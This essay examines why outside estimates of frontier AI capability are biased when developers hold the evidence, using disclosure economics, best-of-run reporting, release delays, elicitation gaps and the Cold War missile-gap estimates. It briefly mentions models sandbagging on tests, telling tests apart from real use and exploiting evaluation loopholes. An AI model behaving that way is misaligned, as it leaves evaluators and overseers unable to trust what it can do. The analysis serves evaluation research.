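# Biases in outside estimates of frontier AI capabilities when developers hold the evidence

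## Who estimates AI capability and who holds the evidence

An outside estimate of AI capability is a judgement of what an AI system can do, made by anyone other than its developer. Governments, investors and safety researchers rely on such estimates. Outside estimators are at a disadvantage because the developer holds most of the evidence and decides how much of it to show.

In November 2026, for example, OpenAI's chief scientist published internal figures for the log-perplexity of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. It is the average, over every token (a word or piece of a word) in the text, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token before seeing it. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to Free Press Journal's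 *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, and a model at about 0.76 began to answer long-standing open problems in mathematics. If the logarithms are natural ones, 0.99 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%, and 0.76 means about 47%.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the log-perplexity figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

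People outside OpenAI can't really check this. The test text comes from OpenAI's own codebase. To reproduce even one point on the chart, an outsider would need that code and the base model, meaning the model after its first and largest stage of training, before the company turns it into a product. OpenAI keeps both private. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that other labs' figures are not available for comparison.

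The cause of the speed-up is just as hard to establish. OpenAI attributes it mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to AI automating the work. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) reached a similar view from fragments of public information. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up its training for two years, and its president described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once. On that reading, progress sped up because a backlog of research cleared, so the speed-up is weak evidence about the future pace. Testing this would require the dates and computing budgets of individual training runs, which OpenAI also holds.

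None of this suggests that OpenAI falsified the numbers. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) thanked the company for publishing them even though doing so put it at a real disadvantage. But an outsider who uses the curve as evidence is still trusting OpenAI to have reported it accurately.

### The terms

A capability is something a system can do under stated conditions. The same model can look strong or weak depending on who tests it and how.

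Elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance through prompting, tools, computing budget, and sometimes extra training. Poor elicitation produces low scores that look exactly like low ability. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, writes in *Frontier Capability Assessments* that a low score may mean that the model cannot do the task, that it refused to answer, or that it deliberately underperformed, which the field calls sandbagging.

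The harness is the software around a model during a test, which supplies its tools, memory and instructions. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found no speed-up on an index built from the coding benchmark WeirdML V2, although progress on other measures sped up at about the time that companies began training models to reason at length. WeirdML V2 gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on working under such tight limits. The lack of a speed-up may therefore reflect the harness as much as the models.

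A checkpoint is a saved version of a model at one point in its training. A company may give testers one checkpoint and release another. The two can differ greatly in capability, since an earlier checkpoint may do badly on tests that the model would pass a few weeks later, after further training.

If ten people estimate a model's ability and miss by different amounts in both directions, their errors are scatter, and averaging the ten estimates helps. If most of them miss in the same direction, the error is a bias, which averaging doesn't remove. Ten estimators who all rely on the same company announcement can easily share a bias.

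### What the developer knows

Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, drew up a list of what companies ought to reveal about the models they use in-house. Read the other way round, it is a fair guide to what outsiders lack. Together with the matters that arise in any test, the main items are these:

- Unreleased models. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates spoke to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, and the sources said that both companies have models far more powerful than anything they have released. The sources are anonymous, and the article gives no scores.
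- Failed and repeated test runs. A model's answers vary from one run to the next. The developer sees every run, while the reader of an announcement sees the result that the developer chose to print.
- Training compute, the amount of calculation that went into a model. Charnock and colleagues also want to know what share of a company's computing for running models goes to internal ones, because a model that gets more computing time per question can perform far beyond what its training alone would suggest.
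- Elicitation effort. A score means one thing if engineers spent an afternoon on it and another if they spent three months.
- Usage logs: what tasks staff hand to the models, whether the models run without human steering for seconds or for days, and how many of the resulting changes to the training software a human expert reviews.

Outsiders can sometimes examine what a hidden model produces. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years. Mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model that helped write it, but they cannot learn from it how many attempts failed, what the computing cost, or how much the human contributed. The proof is therefore good evidence that the system can produce such a result, but it says little about how reliably the system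 does so.

Regulation requires developers to share only a little of their evidence. California's SB 53 requires them to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and to submit quarterly summaries, and the European Union's code of practice calls for a description of how a model has been used. According to Charnock and colleagues, neither specifies what information about internal models a company must disclose or make public.

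The gap between what developers and outsiders know will probably widen. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) expect non-public information to matter more over time, partly because companies may keep their most dangerous systems in-house, and partly because publishing details of a risk can help people exploit it. The second reason is legitimate, so outsiders cannot treat a developer's silence as a sign that it has something to hide.

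### The estimators and their access

Public benchmark groups, such as Epoch AI, work mostly with models that anyone can pay to use. They choose their own problems, run them, and publish the scores, so they can judge independently how a released model performs in their harness. But the developer still decides when to release a model and which version to offer, and the groups have no access to models that stay in-house. Brundage and colleagues note that most third-party assessments likewise rely on public information and public products.

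Independent evaluators such as METR sometimes get more access, which can include a model before its release, internal documents and interviews with staff. In exchange, they sign a contract with the developer. Brundage and colleagues describe one-off agreements, with terms the public rarely sees, that let the developer substantially influence the timing and scope of an assessment and what the evaluator publishes. Terms also differ within a single company. OpenAI named four outside assessors in November 2026, and one of them, Apollo Research, obtained four months of work inside the company. OpenAI can still withhold information from Apollo on grounds such as security and intellectual property, and it chooses which staff Apollo may talk to. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports these terms. It was published by Mother Jones, whose parent organisation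 has sued OpenAI. The most ambitious version of this arrangement is the embedded evaluator, an outsider with access close to an employee's.

Government institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) can bring national-security expertise that companies lack. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI let both institutes attack non-public versions of their safety filters, and the testers found ways through that the companies then used to strengthen the filters. In the United States, though, this access depends on the companies' goodwill. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, by Egan, Michaels and Withers, said in late 2025 that a handful of companies held most of the technical expertise and that they shared information with the federal government voluntarily. It said this sharing would probably prove insufficient as the companies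 had more to lose from openness. It also put the private share of American computing power at almost 94%. An institute without comparable computing power cannot rebuild a model to see what it does.

Forecasters extrapolate the series that benchmark groups and evaluators produce, so their forecasts contain every error in the series plus their own. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that they have been overestimating the time horizon, the length of task (in skilled-human working time) that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR measures it on test tasks, and forecasters extrapolate METR's chart. Naam compares those extrapolations with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, and finds that on real work OpenAI's horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts imply. He attributes the gap to benchmarks favouring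 tidy tasks that a program can mark right or wrong.

He may well be right about tidy tasks. But his correction also relies on developer-held evidence, though different evidence, and four months is a short time to judge a trend. He also says that his critique uses little or no Anthropic data because Anthropic has not released data as detailed or as high in quality. Outsiders' picture of "AI in real work" is therefore skewed towards the companies that publish most.

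Intelligence agencies have tools that the others lack, such as intercepted communications, human sources and satellite photographs. American agencies face legal limits on spying on American companies, so they are better placed to study foreign ones. They don't need a developer's permission to study it, but they must interpret fragments of evidence without its help.

### How an intelligence estimate is made

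US intelligence agencies were estimating things they could not inspect long before anyone was estimating AI, and they have a settled procedure for it. A National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) is their formal joint judgement on one question, such as how many long-range missiles a rival state will have in five years.

A senior analyst first writes the terms of reference, which set the question, the period it covers and what each agency will contribute. The drafters then gather the collection, meaning whatever the agencies have obtained, such as photographs, intercepts, defectors' accounts and shipping records. The collection never covers the whole question, so the drafters fill the gaps with assumptions. For example, they can measure the roof of a missile plant from a satellite photograph, but to estimate how many missiles it makes per year, they must assume how much floor space each missile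 needs and how many shifts the plant works. A second shift could roughly double the estimate. Careful drafters state these assumptions so that readers can see which parts of the estimate rest on observation.

Next the draft goes to the other agencies, whose representatives argue over it line by line. Their interests differ. An air force's intelligence branch, for example, belongs to a service that wants money to counter enemy bombers, so a high estimate of the enemy bomber fleet can help its budget. Bargaining also tends to produce wording that every agency can accept, which may be vaguer than what any one of them believes. As a safeguard, an agency that disagrees with a passage may record its dissent, traditionally in a footnote. The heads of the agencies approve the final text, and modern estimates label confidence in the main judgements as high, moderate or low.

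Outside estimates of AI often use the same kinds of material without the procedure. The forum comment on OpenAI's curve combines an executive's remark, an assumption that the largest training runs last three to four months, and a guess about which model was which. Its writer says that it may not be true. The closest equivalent to a joint text is probably the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with guidance from over 100 experts, including nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. The writing team had full discretion over the content. The advisory panel gave technical feedback without endorsing any particular policy, and nobody had to sign off on the report line by line or register a dissent.

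### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

AI companies, like ministries that run missile programs, control the evidence outsiders use to assess them. They can choose what to show and when, and they know that someone is watching.

AI developers differ greatly from hostile weapons programmes, however. A developer can invite evaluators in, answer their questions and publish its own loss curves, which hostile weapons programmes do not do outside arms-control agreements. It also sells its product, so outsiders can run any test they like on at least the released version. But a company that needs customers and investors also has a reason to talk up its models' capabilities. In the United States, the government is itself an outsider. Nuclear weapons came out of state laboratories such as Los Alamos, but Egan and colleagues point out that private companies have dominated modern AI.

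The most important difference for estimation is that the developer may not know what its model can do, so even an outsider with all of the company's files would have only its best guess. Engineers design a missile to reach a certain range, whereas a company trains a language model and then tests it to find out its abilities. OpenAI expects new capabilities as its models reach a log-perplexity between 0.68 and 0.7, but Free Press Journal reports that the company does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them. Testing has also become harder. Bengio and colleagues found that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

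### Why bias is hard to establish

Showing that an estimate was wrong requires a better measurement to compare it with. Bias in a group of estimates takes many such comparisons to establish, with most of the errors in the same direction. For weapons, better measurements sometimes become available when analysts count missiles with new satellites, inspectors enter buildings, or archives open. An overestimate or underestimate is then an estimate above or below what that evidence established.

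AI capability estimates often never get a fair retest. That would require the same checkpoint, but companies replace and retire models within months. It would also require the same benchmark, and benchmarks fall out of use once models score near the top. Even a retest on the right model can be ambiguous. If better elicitation produces a higher score under the same conditions, the old estimate was too low. But a lower score could mean either that the original was inflated, for example because test problems had leaked into the training data, or that the second team put less effort into eliciting the model's best performance.

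In the dispute over time horizons, METR's tasks and OpenAI's internal usage data give different pictures of what AI can do, and Naam treats the usage data as the correct standard for judging the forecasts. A defender of the forecasts could reply that the usage data understates what the model can do, because results in office work also reflect unclear instructions and missing context. Each side relies on a different measure, and no third measurement yet exists that would settle the disagreement.

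OpenAI's log-perplexity cannot serve as a common measure of AI capability. In a list of its weaknesses reproduced in Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, Pachocki acknowledges that developers use different test data and training mixtures, that the number doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and that it misses the large gains from letting a model reason step by step before it answers.

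## How selective disclosure, release delays and weak testing distort an estimate

Even without a better measurement, an outsider can often work out which way an estimate is likely to err by asking how the evidence became public. The developer decides whether to publish a score and which run to publish. The public gets the model some months after the staff do, and testers vary in how much effort they put in. Simple models exist for each of these steps. The worked examples are illustrative, with inputs chosen for easy arithmetic rather than measured at any AI company.

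### Why silence should count as bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller whose boxes can hold anything from zero to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may print it on the label, but may not lie. If the label reads "at least six apples", the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have printed seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, a blank label means an empty box. Buyers who follow this reasoning assume the lowest number consistent with the label, so the seller may as well print the true number. This holds even for a monopolist who will never see the customer again, and who therefore has the most to gain from misleading people.

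Suppose a test is scored from 0 to 100, every score is equally likely, and everyone knows that each developer has run it. If readers assumed that silent developers were average, at 50, every developer with a score above 50 would publish. The silent ones would then average 25, so those above 25 would publish too, and so on down to zero. Economists call this unravelling. Kevin Smith of Stanford uses the same argument for students who decide whether to reveal their grades (*Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*).

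Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result with a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but can't alter them. If the buyer can detect that something is missing, the buyer does best to adopt what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism" and assume that anything the salesman hides is very unfavourable. The salesman's best response is then to show everything.

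By this logic, if a developer says its model scores "above 80%", the model scores 80%. But this holds only if claims are true, easy to make and easy to check. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can verify after the sale, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is hard to verify. Outsiders can check a released model's score fairly easily by buying access and rerunning the test. They can't do this for a model that never leaves the company, so its score is closer to the doctor's claim unless an auditor or the threat of a lawsuit stands behind it.

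### When outsiders cannot tell whether a score exists

The argument also holds only if readers know that there is something to hide. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without affecting future earnings. His model, as Smith describes it, adds the possibility that a manager has no information and can't prove it. Managers with bad news can then stay silent and be mistaken for managers with no news. The market can't tell the two groups apart, so it prices both somewhere in between.

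The same thing can happen with a test score. Let p be the probability that the developer has a score at all, and let x be the threshold, as a fraction of 100, below which it keeps the score to itself. Silence then comes from two groups:

- Developers with no score. Their share of all developers is 1 − p, and their models average 1/2.
- Developers with a score below x. Their share is p·x, and their models average x/2.

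The average ability behind silence is therefore

[(1 − p)/2 + p·x²/2] / [(1 − p) + p·x].

A developer whose score sits exactly at the threshold must be indifferent between publishing x and being taken for a silent developer, so x must equal this average. Multiplying out gives

p·x²/2 + (1 − p)·x − (1 − p)/2 = 0,

and the solution simplifies to x = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)). The threshold is also the right estimate of the model's score when the developer says nothing. The last column shows the opposite case, in which the developer wants its model to look weak.

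| Chance that the developer has a score | How often it stays silent | Estimate after silence, if it wants to look strong | Estimate after silence, if it wants to look weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71% | 41.4 | 58.6 |
| 90% | 32% | 24.0 | 76.0 |
| 99% | 10% | 9.1 | 90.9 |

When p, the chance that a developer has a score, is 50%, silence is only weak evidence of a low score, because most silent developers have nothing to report. When p is 90%, about two thirds of silent developers are hiding a score. As p approaches 100%, the estimate for a silent developer falls towards zero, as in Grossman's result.

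A reader who ignores silence keeps an estimate of 50 throughout, which is 8.6 points too high in the first row and 26 too high in the second. This error is a bias because every reader who makes it overestimates.

These figures assume that the developer expects most readers to be sceptical. If it knew that everybody would read silence as a score of 50, it would withhold every score below 50, including some it would otherwise have published. The true average behind silence would then be 41.7 or 29.5, slightly higher than in the table. This fits a result Smith cites, that the equilibrium in Dye's model gives the lowest average behind silence of any disclosure policy. The table is therefore the pessimistic end of the range, though for p = 50% the two assumptions give nearly the same average.

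Sceptical readers also prevent a developer from raising its average reputation by hiding bad scores. They mark down a silent developer by just enough to cancel what it gains from hiding them, so its reputation averages 50 whether or not it does so. When readers ignore silence, the same developer averages 56 if p is 50% and 61 if p is 90%.

In this model, a developer that publishes a lot does not necessarily have good AI models. Smith shows that when scores follow a bell curve, the probability of disclosure depends only on how often a developer has something to publish, not on the average score or the spread. If everyone already knows that one company's AI models are better, readers expect more of it, and its threshold for publishing rises to match.

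For AI, p must be close to 100% for standard coding and reasoning tests, because developers run these constantly. For an expensive study, such as a trial of whether a model helps novices with laboratory work, outsiders may not know whether anyone ran one. So a score missing from the usual benchmark table should worry a reader more than the absence of an unusual experiment.

A developer may have a reason other than embarrassment to withhold a score that readers know exists. A model that Verrecchia published in 1983, also in Smith's slides, assumes that publishing causes the developer a fixed loss, c. On the 0 to 100 test, a developer that certainly has a score then withholds it if it is below 2c, and the withheld scores average c. If the loss is equivalent to 10 points, the developer withholds scores below 20, and readers should estimate a withheld score at 10. Smith thinks losses of this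 sort are the likelier explanation for withholding whenever managers plainly have the information.

AI developers have reasons to withhold information even when it isn't bad news. Charnock and colleagues point out that details of how a company splits its computing power could reveal its research strategy, or a big training run well before release. News that a rival has shifted computing power towards in-house use might also push other companies to speed up. Silence about computing power is therefore weaker evidence of bad news than silence about a benchmark.

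### Developers that would rather look weak

A company with customers and investors usually wants a high score, but on some tests it may want a low one. A high score for helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons can bring regulation, bad press and expensive safeguards. Disclosing even an ordinary-looking fact can also harm a developer. Charnock and colleagues expect that a company that admits it runs its models with little human oversight could attract scrutiny from the public and regulators.

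If the developer instead prefers low scores, it publishes those and withholds high ones, so silence implies a score of 58.6 when p is 50% and 76.0 when p is 90%. A reader who ignores silence and stays at 50 underestimates the score by exactly as much as they overestimated it before. Ignoring silence therefore leads people to overrate a company's products and underrate their dangers.

The outsider therefore has to know which way the developer wants to err, and that can be hard to tell. If the outsider thinks the two motives are equally likely, the hidden low scores and hidden high scores balance. The right estimate after silence is then 50, whatever p is, so silence is worthless as evidence. It becomes informative again only if the outsider knows something about the motive, perhaps from the developer's safety policy or from what a high score would oblige the developer to do.

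A firm's willingness to disclose also depends on how rivals will react. In Smith's account of the economics, a firm gladly publishes good news that discourages competitors, such as progress on a technology that only it has. It tends to keep quiet about good news that would encourage them, such as strong demand for a product that they sell too. When an AI developer finds a new training method, publishing the result can do both, discouraging rivals who can't copy the method and guiding the investments of those who can.

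In other models, a firm publishes only middling results. Smith mentions one by Wagenhofer from 1990, in which good news makes another party more likely to act in a way that harms the firm. A developer that wants to impress investors without alarming regulators might behave like this. Its published scores could then be respectable but unremarkable even if it had some very high unpublished ones. However, Wagenhofer's model is about firms in general and doesn't show how common such behaviour is in AI.

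### Whether people discount silence enough

All of this depends on how readers treat silence, which experiments can test. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports one such experiment, a simple game between senders and receivers. The sender held private information and chose whether to disclose it, and the receiver then acted on the disclosure or the lack of one. The researchers also asked senders what they expected receivers to do, and receivers what they believed about the withheld information, to check whether players acted on their beliefs and whether those beliefs were right.

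The senders did roughly what the theory predicts, disclosing favourable information and withholding unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and on average those expectations were accurate. The receivers did worse, because many of them did not believe the hidden information was as bad as it was. Their actions followed their stated beliefs, so they weren't merely careless in choosing an action. Jin and colleagues note repeated feedback as an exception, since the excess trust appeared when receivers did not get it.

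When the developer with a 90% chance of having a score stays silent, a reader should lower their estimate from 50 to 24. A reader who goes only halfway, to 37, would probably feel quite sceptical but would still be 13 points too high.

Playing a laboratory game is very different from reading a model's safety report in a government office. Professional readers may recognize selective reporting, and they may have seen the same company leave things out before. But people in the game did badly when they got no feedback, and feedback is normally missing for AI too. An outsider who misjudges a withheld score seldom learns what it was, because companies retire models and rarely publish old internal results. I would not expect experience alone to correct such mistakes.

 

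### Reporting the best of several runs

A developer can also mislead with a true score by running the test many times and publishing only the best result. In one version of Milgrom's sales game, the salesman likewise shows only the most favourable items in his data.

The size of the error follows from standard statistics. If a model's score varies from run to run along a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of n independent runs will on average be

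μ + e(n)·σ,

where e(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard bell curve. It is 0.56 for two runs, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. With a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of ten runs overstates the model by about 4.6 points and the best of a hundred by about 7.5. Most of the gain comes early, so a company doesn't need to cheat on an industrial scale to get it.

Reporting only the best of several runs inflates scores most on small tests. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of solving each problem. Its score will have a standard deviation of about 3 points on a test of 230 problems, and about 6.5 points on a test of 50. On the smaller test, the best of ten runs will be about 10 points too high on average, which is enough to make an ordinary model look like a leader.

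*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates AI developers, testers, customers, funders and regulators. In each round the tester takes a noisy measurement of every model, and the published score is the highest measurement so far, so it can rise but never fall. If a developer's ability stayed the same for all 40 rounds and the measurement noise had a standard deviation of 3 points, its published score would end up about 6.5 points too high. The rule is an assumption about how public reporting works, and the simulation is meant to suggest hypotheses, so it can't show how often real companies publish only their best scores.

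The error appears even without any selection by developers. If ten equally good models each take a test once, the top score will on average be 4.6 points above that model's true ability. Milgrom describes the same effect in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the value of the prize. A reader who looks only at the leader of each new ranking will keep overestimating it.

Anyone who knows n and σ can make the correction by subtracting e(n)·σ, but the developer holds both numbers. If the developer wants its model to look weak, it can publish the worst of ten runs, and the correction must then be added instead of subtracted.

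### Release delay

Delay causes an error even if every published number is honest. Suppose capability doubles every D months on some measure, and the developer has had its best model in-house for L months before the public gets one as good. Outsiders who treat the best public model as the frontier then understate the true frontier by a factor of

2^(L/D).

If capability on that measure doubles every four months and the best in-house model is four months ahead of anything outsiders can test, it is twice as capable. A six-month lead makes it 2.8 times as capable. If the doubling time is seven months, a six-month lead makes it only 1.8 times as capable. The same delay therefore distorts outside estimates more when progress is fast, which is also when people most want to know where the frontier is.

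The formula suits quantities that grow by doubling, such as the time horizon. Models that outsiders cannot test are a serious problem for estimates of the time horizon. For an index that rises by a fixed number of points each month, the shortfall is the monthly gain multiplied by L.

A constant release delay shifts the outsiders' trend line to the right without changing its slope, but a changing delay distorts the slope. Suppose that true capability doubles every four months and that the delay grows from two months to six over one year. Outsiders see only eight months' worth of progress in those twelve months. They measure a doubling time of six months and conclude that AI progress has slowed, when companies are only holding models back for longer. If companies then clear the backlog, outsiders will see an equally illusory acceleration.

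The delay L is partly a choice, so it depends on decisions about disclosure. *Not Only What But also When* extends Dye's model to two periods and two pieces of information. It uses drug trials as an example, since a company need not publish a trial's results promptly. A manager deciding whether to disclose one result today has to consider that another may arrive tomorrow. The timing of an announcement therefore gives readers information beyond its content.

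A developer can shorten outsiders' lag without releasing the model itself. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic published detailed benchmark results for its Mythos model, including a jump in cyber capability, before releasing it. They propose that developers report scores for in-house models at every major update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. If capability doubles every four months, a 90-day-old report understates the frontier by a factor of about 1.7, and a 45-day-old report by about 1.3. Such reporting would clearly improve on a six-month lead, provided the scores were sound.

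### Weak elicitation

Poor elicitation enters a test score as a subtraction:

measured score = true capability − elicitation gap + noise,

where the elicitation gap is whatever the tester's set-up failed to draw out. The gap can be zero but not negative. Apart from noise and outright errors such as leaked test problems, a score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do.

Suppose a model can score 70 with the best possible set-up, but a tester using a weaker harness gets only 55. Averaging a hundred runs will narrow the margin of error, but the result will still be very close to 55. Ten testers who all use that harness will get similar results, all about 15 points too low.

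The number of attempts alone can produce much larger gaps than that. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, and a program can recognise a correct answer, its chance of success in k attempts is 1 − 0.8^k. One attempt gives 20% and ten attempts give 89%. Both figures are correct, but somebody who wants to know whether a determined attacker could use the model should look at the second, which a tester who can make only one attempt will never see. Real attempts are seldom independent, since a model often repeats its mistakes, so the true gain would usually be smaller.

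Outsiders are more prone to weak elicitation than developers. Charnock and colleagues describe the harder tests, in which a model carries out long programming or research tasks, as difficult to run reliably and say they require a lot of computing power and careful choices of method. A developer's engineers have the hardware and know the model's quirks. Weak elicitation may therefore explain why a developer's score and an outside score differ, as they did for OpenAI's o3 model.

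A developer has more reason to maximize its model's score on a coding test that customers will read about than to spend three months finding out how well the model can plan an attack. If it therefore puts less effort into testing dangerous capabilities, the elicitation gap will tend to be largest for those capabilities, and the developer's own figures for them will be too low, as will everyone else's.

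Good elicitation and best-of-n selection are easy to confuse because both involve trying many things and keeping the best. If a tester tries ten equally good prompts whose scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best score will on average be 4.6 points above the mean, and the tester will think that prompt drew out more of the model's capability. To check whether the gain is real, the tester can rerun the winning prompt on fresh attempts and report the average of the new runs alone, since a gain that came from luck will disappear.

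### What the models leave out

The disclosure models assume that a firm cares only about what people think of it today. But managers disclose bad news quite often, and Smith cites a 2020 study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma which found that voluntary disclosure models can't explain how often. One likely reason is that a manager who admits to a poor result today may be believed about a good one next year. Another is the fear of being sued for withholding bad news.

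Both could apply to AI developers. Charnock and colleagues argue that disclosures give outsiders a record to check later claims against, and that companies may want to be seen as the best in their class, particularly when a competitor has just been more open. To the extent that these incentives work, developers withhold results less often than Dye's model predicts, and the scores they publish are less flattering. The incentives should be stronger for a company that expects to need regulators' trust for years than for one that is about to raise money.

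Legal duties change the calculation more directly. In Grossman's model, a law that forces sellers to disclose adds nothing to a law against lying, since sellers disclose everything anyway. In Dye's model it can add something, even if it doesn't require the score itself to be disclosed. A rule that made developers announce which tests they had run would bring p to 100% for those tests, and readers could draw the harsh conclusion from any missing result. Confidential reports do less for the public. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving high-level summaries to general readers and the sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties, which would correct the regulators' estimates but leave everybody else to interpret the gaps.

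An omission is hardest to repair when the developer itself lacks the information. In Dye's model, luck determines whether a manager has the information, but an AI developer can choose whether to find out. If a bad result would oblige it to delay a release, it may prefer not to run the test, and it can then truthfully say that it has no evidence of a dangerous capability. A developer that did run the test, but with a weak harness, may in good faith publish a score of 55 for a model that can reach 70.

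## Intelligence estimates of Soviet missiles and Iraqi weapons

Between 1957 and 1961, US intelligence agencies repeatedly forecast that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could carry nuclear warheads from Soviet territory to the United States. In mid-1961 the Soviet Union had four on launchers. Americans called the supposed Soviet lead the missile gap. Four decades later, the same agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Investigators who searched the country after the 2003 invasion found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. In both cases a secretive government held the evidence, and historians can now compare the estimates with what was there.

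### From factory floor space to a bomber fleet

The missile estimates grew out of an earlier mistake about bombers. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* reprints two accounts of the missile gap: a once-secret CIA history by Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, and a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan. Kaplan begins with a Moscow air show in July 1955, where American attachés counted 28 Bison long-range bombers. Air Force analysts assumed that the Soviets had built about twice as many as they flew.

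The analysts then estimated how many more bombers would follow. They took the size of the factory from German aerial photographs from the Second World War and calculated the most efficient use of its floor space. They assumed two shifts of workers and applied a "learning curve", the American aircraft industry's rule for how output grows as a workforce gains experience. They also added a second factory, which nobody had seen, assuming the Soviets would build one when the first reached peak production. This gave an estimate of about 500 bombers by the early 1960s.

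A second calculation seemed to confirm the figure, but it wasn't independent of the first. American targeting studies suggested that the Soviets would need about 500 bombers to hit all the targets in the United States that analysts thought they wanted to destroy. Both calculations assumed that the Soviet Union wanted a huge bomber force and would run its factories at full capacity to build one.

CIA economists concluded from the numbers painted on the tails of Soviet Bison bombers that the Air Force had overestimated production. They saw planes with numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29, and the manufacturing dates left too little time to have built the missing planes. The factory was evidently building Bisons in batches of five, while the Air Force had assumed ten. This halved the estimate of its output and meant that it was running below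 capacity, so the Soviet Union did not need a second factory. According to Garthoff, in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, the agencies had projected 700 to 800 heavy bombers, but the Soviet Union never fielded more than 150, plus 50 used as tankers.

The agencies dropped the bomber forecast around the time the Soviet Union tested its first ICBM. According to Kaplan, Air Force Intelligence essentially changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the number 500.

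### The forecasts of 1957 and 1958

The agencies' earlier estimates, up to March 1957, put the first operational Soviet ICBMs in 1960 or 1961, which Garthoff considers fairly close. The agencies also acknowledged how little they knew. In CIA's *Soviet Capabilities and Probable Programs in the Guided Missile Field*, they described this as a field where "positive intelligence is minimal".

The Soviets tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* records that the agencies brought forward their expected date for the first ten missiles to between mid-1958 and mid-1959. In November they forecast that the Soviets would have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme.

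CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (December 1957) gives the fullest early estimate. The agencies thought that the Soviet Union could have 100 ICBMs about a year after its first ten, and 500 within two or at most three years of the first ten. Their direct evidence was four launches from the new test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan, two of which had put satellites into orbit. They also knew that the Soviets had fired at least 300 shorter-range missiles since mid-1953. These firings were good evidence that the Soviets had well-trained crews and reliable engines, but not that they were building hundreds of a different missile.

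The published conclusions contain no dissent on the numbers. Army intelligence expected the first model to have a shorter range. The Joint Staff's intelligence chief thought the first two launches were mainly satellite tests and that the real ICBM test programme had not yet started. If the other agencies had agreed with him, ten operational missiles within eighteen months would have looked much less likely.

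The agencies had "arbitrarily defined" a substantial capability as 500 missiles and then asked how soon the Soviets could reach it, so the number was not a forecast. They repeated the exercise in an August 1958 estimate, which the State Department's Office of the Historian published as *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*. A footnote states that the numbers measure Soviet capacity and "do not represent an estimate of probable Soviet requirements or stockpiles". The main text dates the 500 missiles to 1961, or 1962 at the latest, and includes the caveat that there was no direct evidence of preparations for production or deployment.

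The footnote was easy to miss, especially since the agencies also wrote that Soviet planners intended to build a sizeable force as early as practicable. If a country can build 500 missiles by 1961 and wants them as soon as possible, most readers will conclude that it will have 500 missiles in 1961. Even Garthoff, who knows these documents very well, summarises the December 1957 figures as an estimate of missiles deployed.

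### When the tests failed to appear

By the summer of 1958, American sensors had detected only six Soviet ICBM tests. Thomas Lanphier, a colonel who worked for the company that made America's Atlas missile, saw that this didn't fit the forecast that the Soviet Union would soon deploy 100 ICBMs. In his company's experience, a missile needed at least twenty tests before anyone could rely on it. He concluded that the CIA was missing tests and complained to Senator Stuart Symington, then to the CIA's director, Allen Dulles. An Air Force colonel searched for the missing tests and found none. According to Kaplan, Dulles and his staff slowly came to accept the possibility that the count was right and the forecast was wrong.

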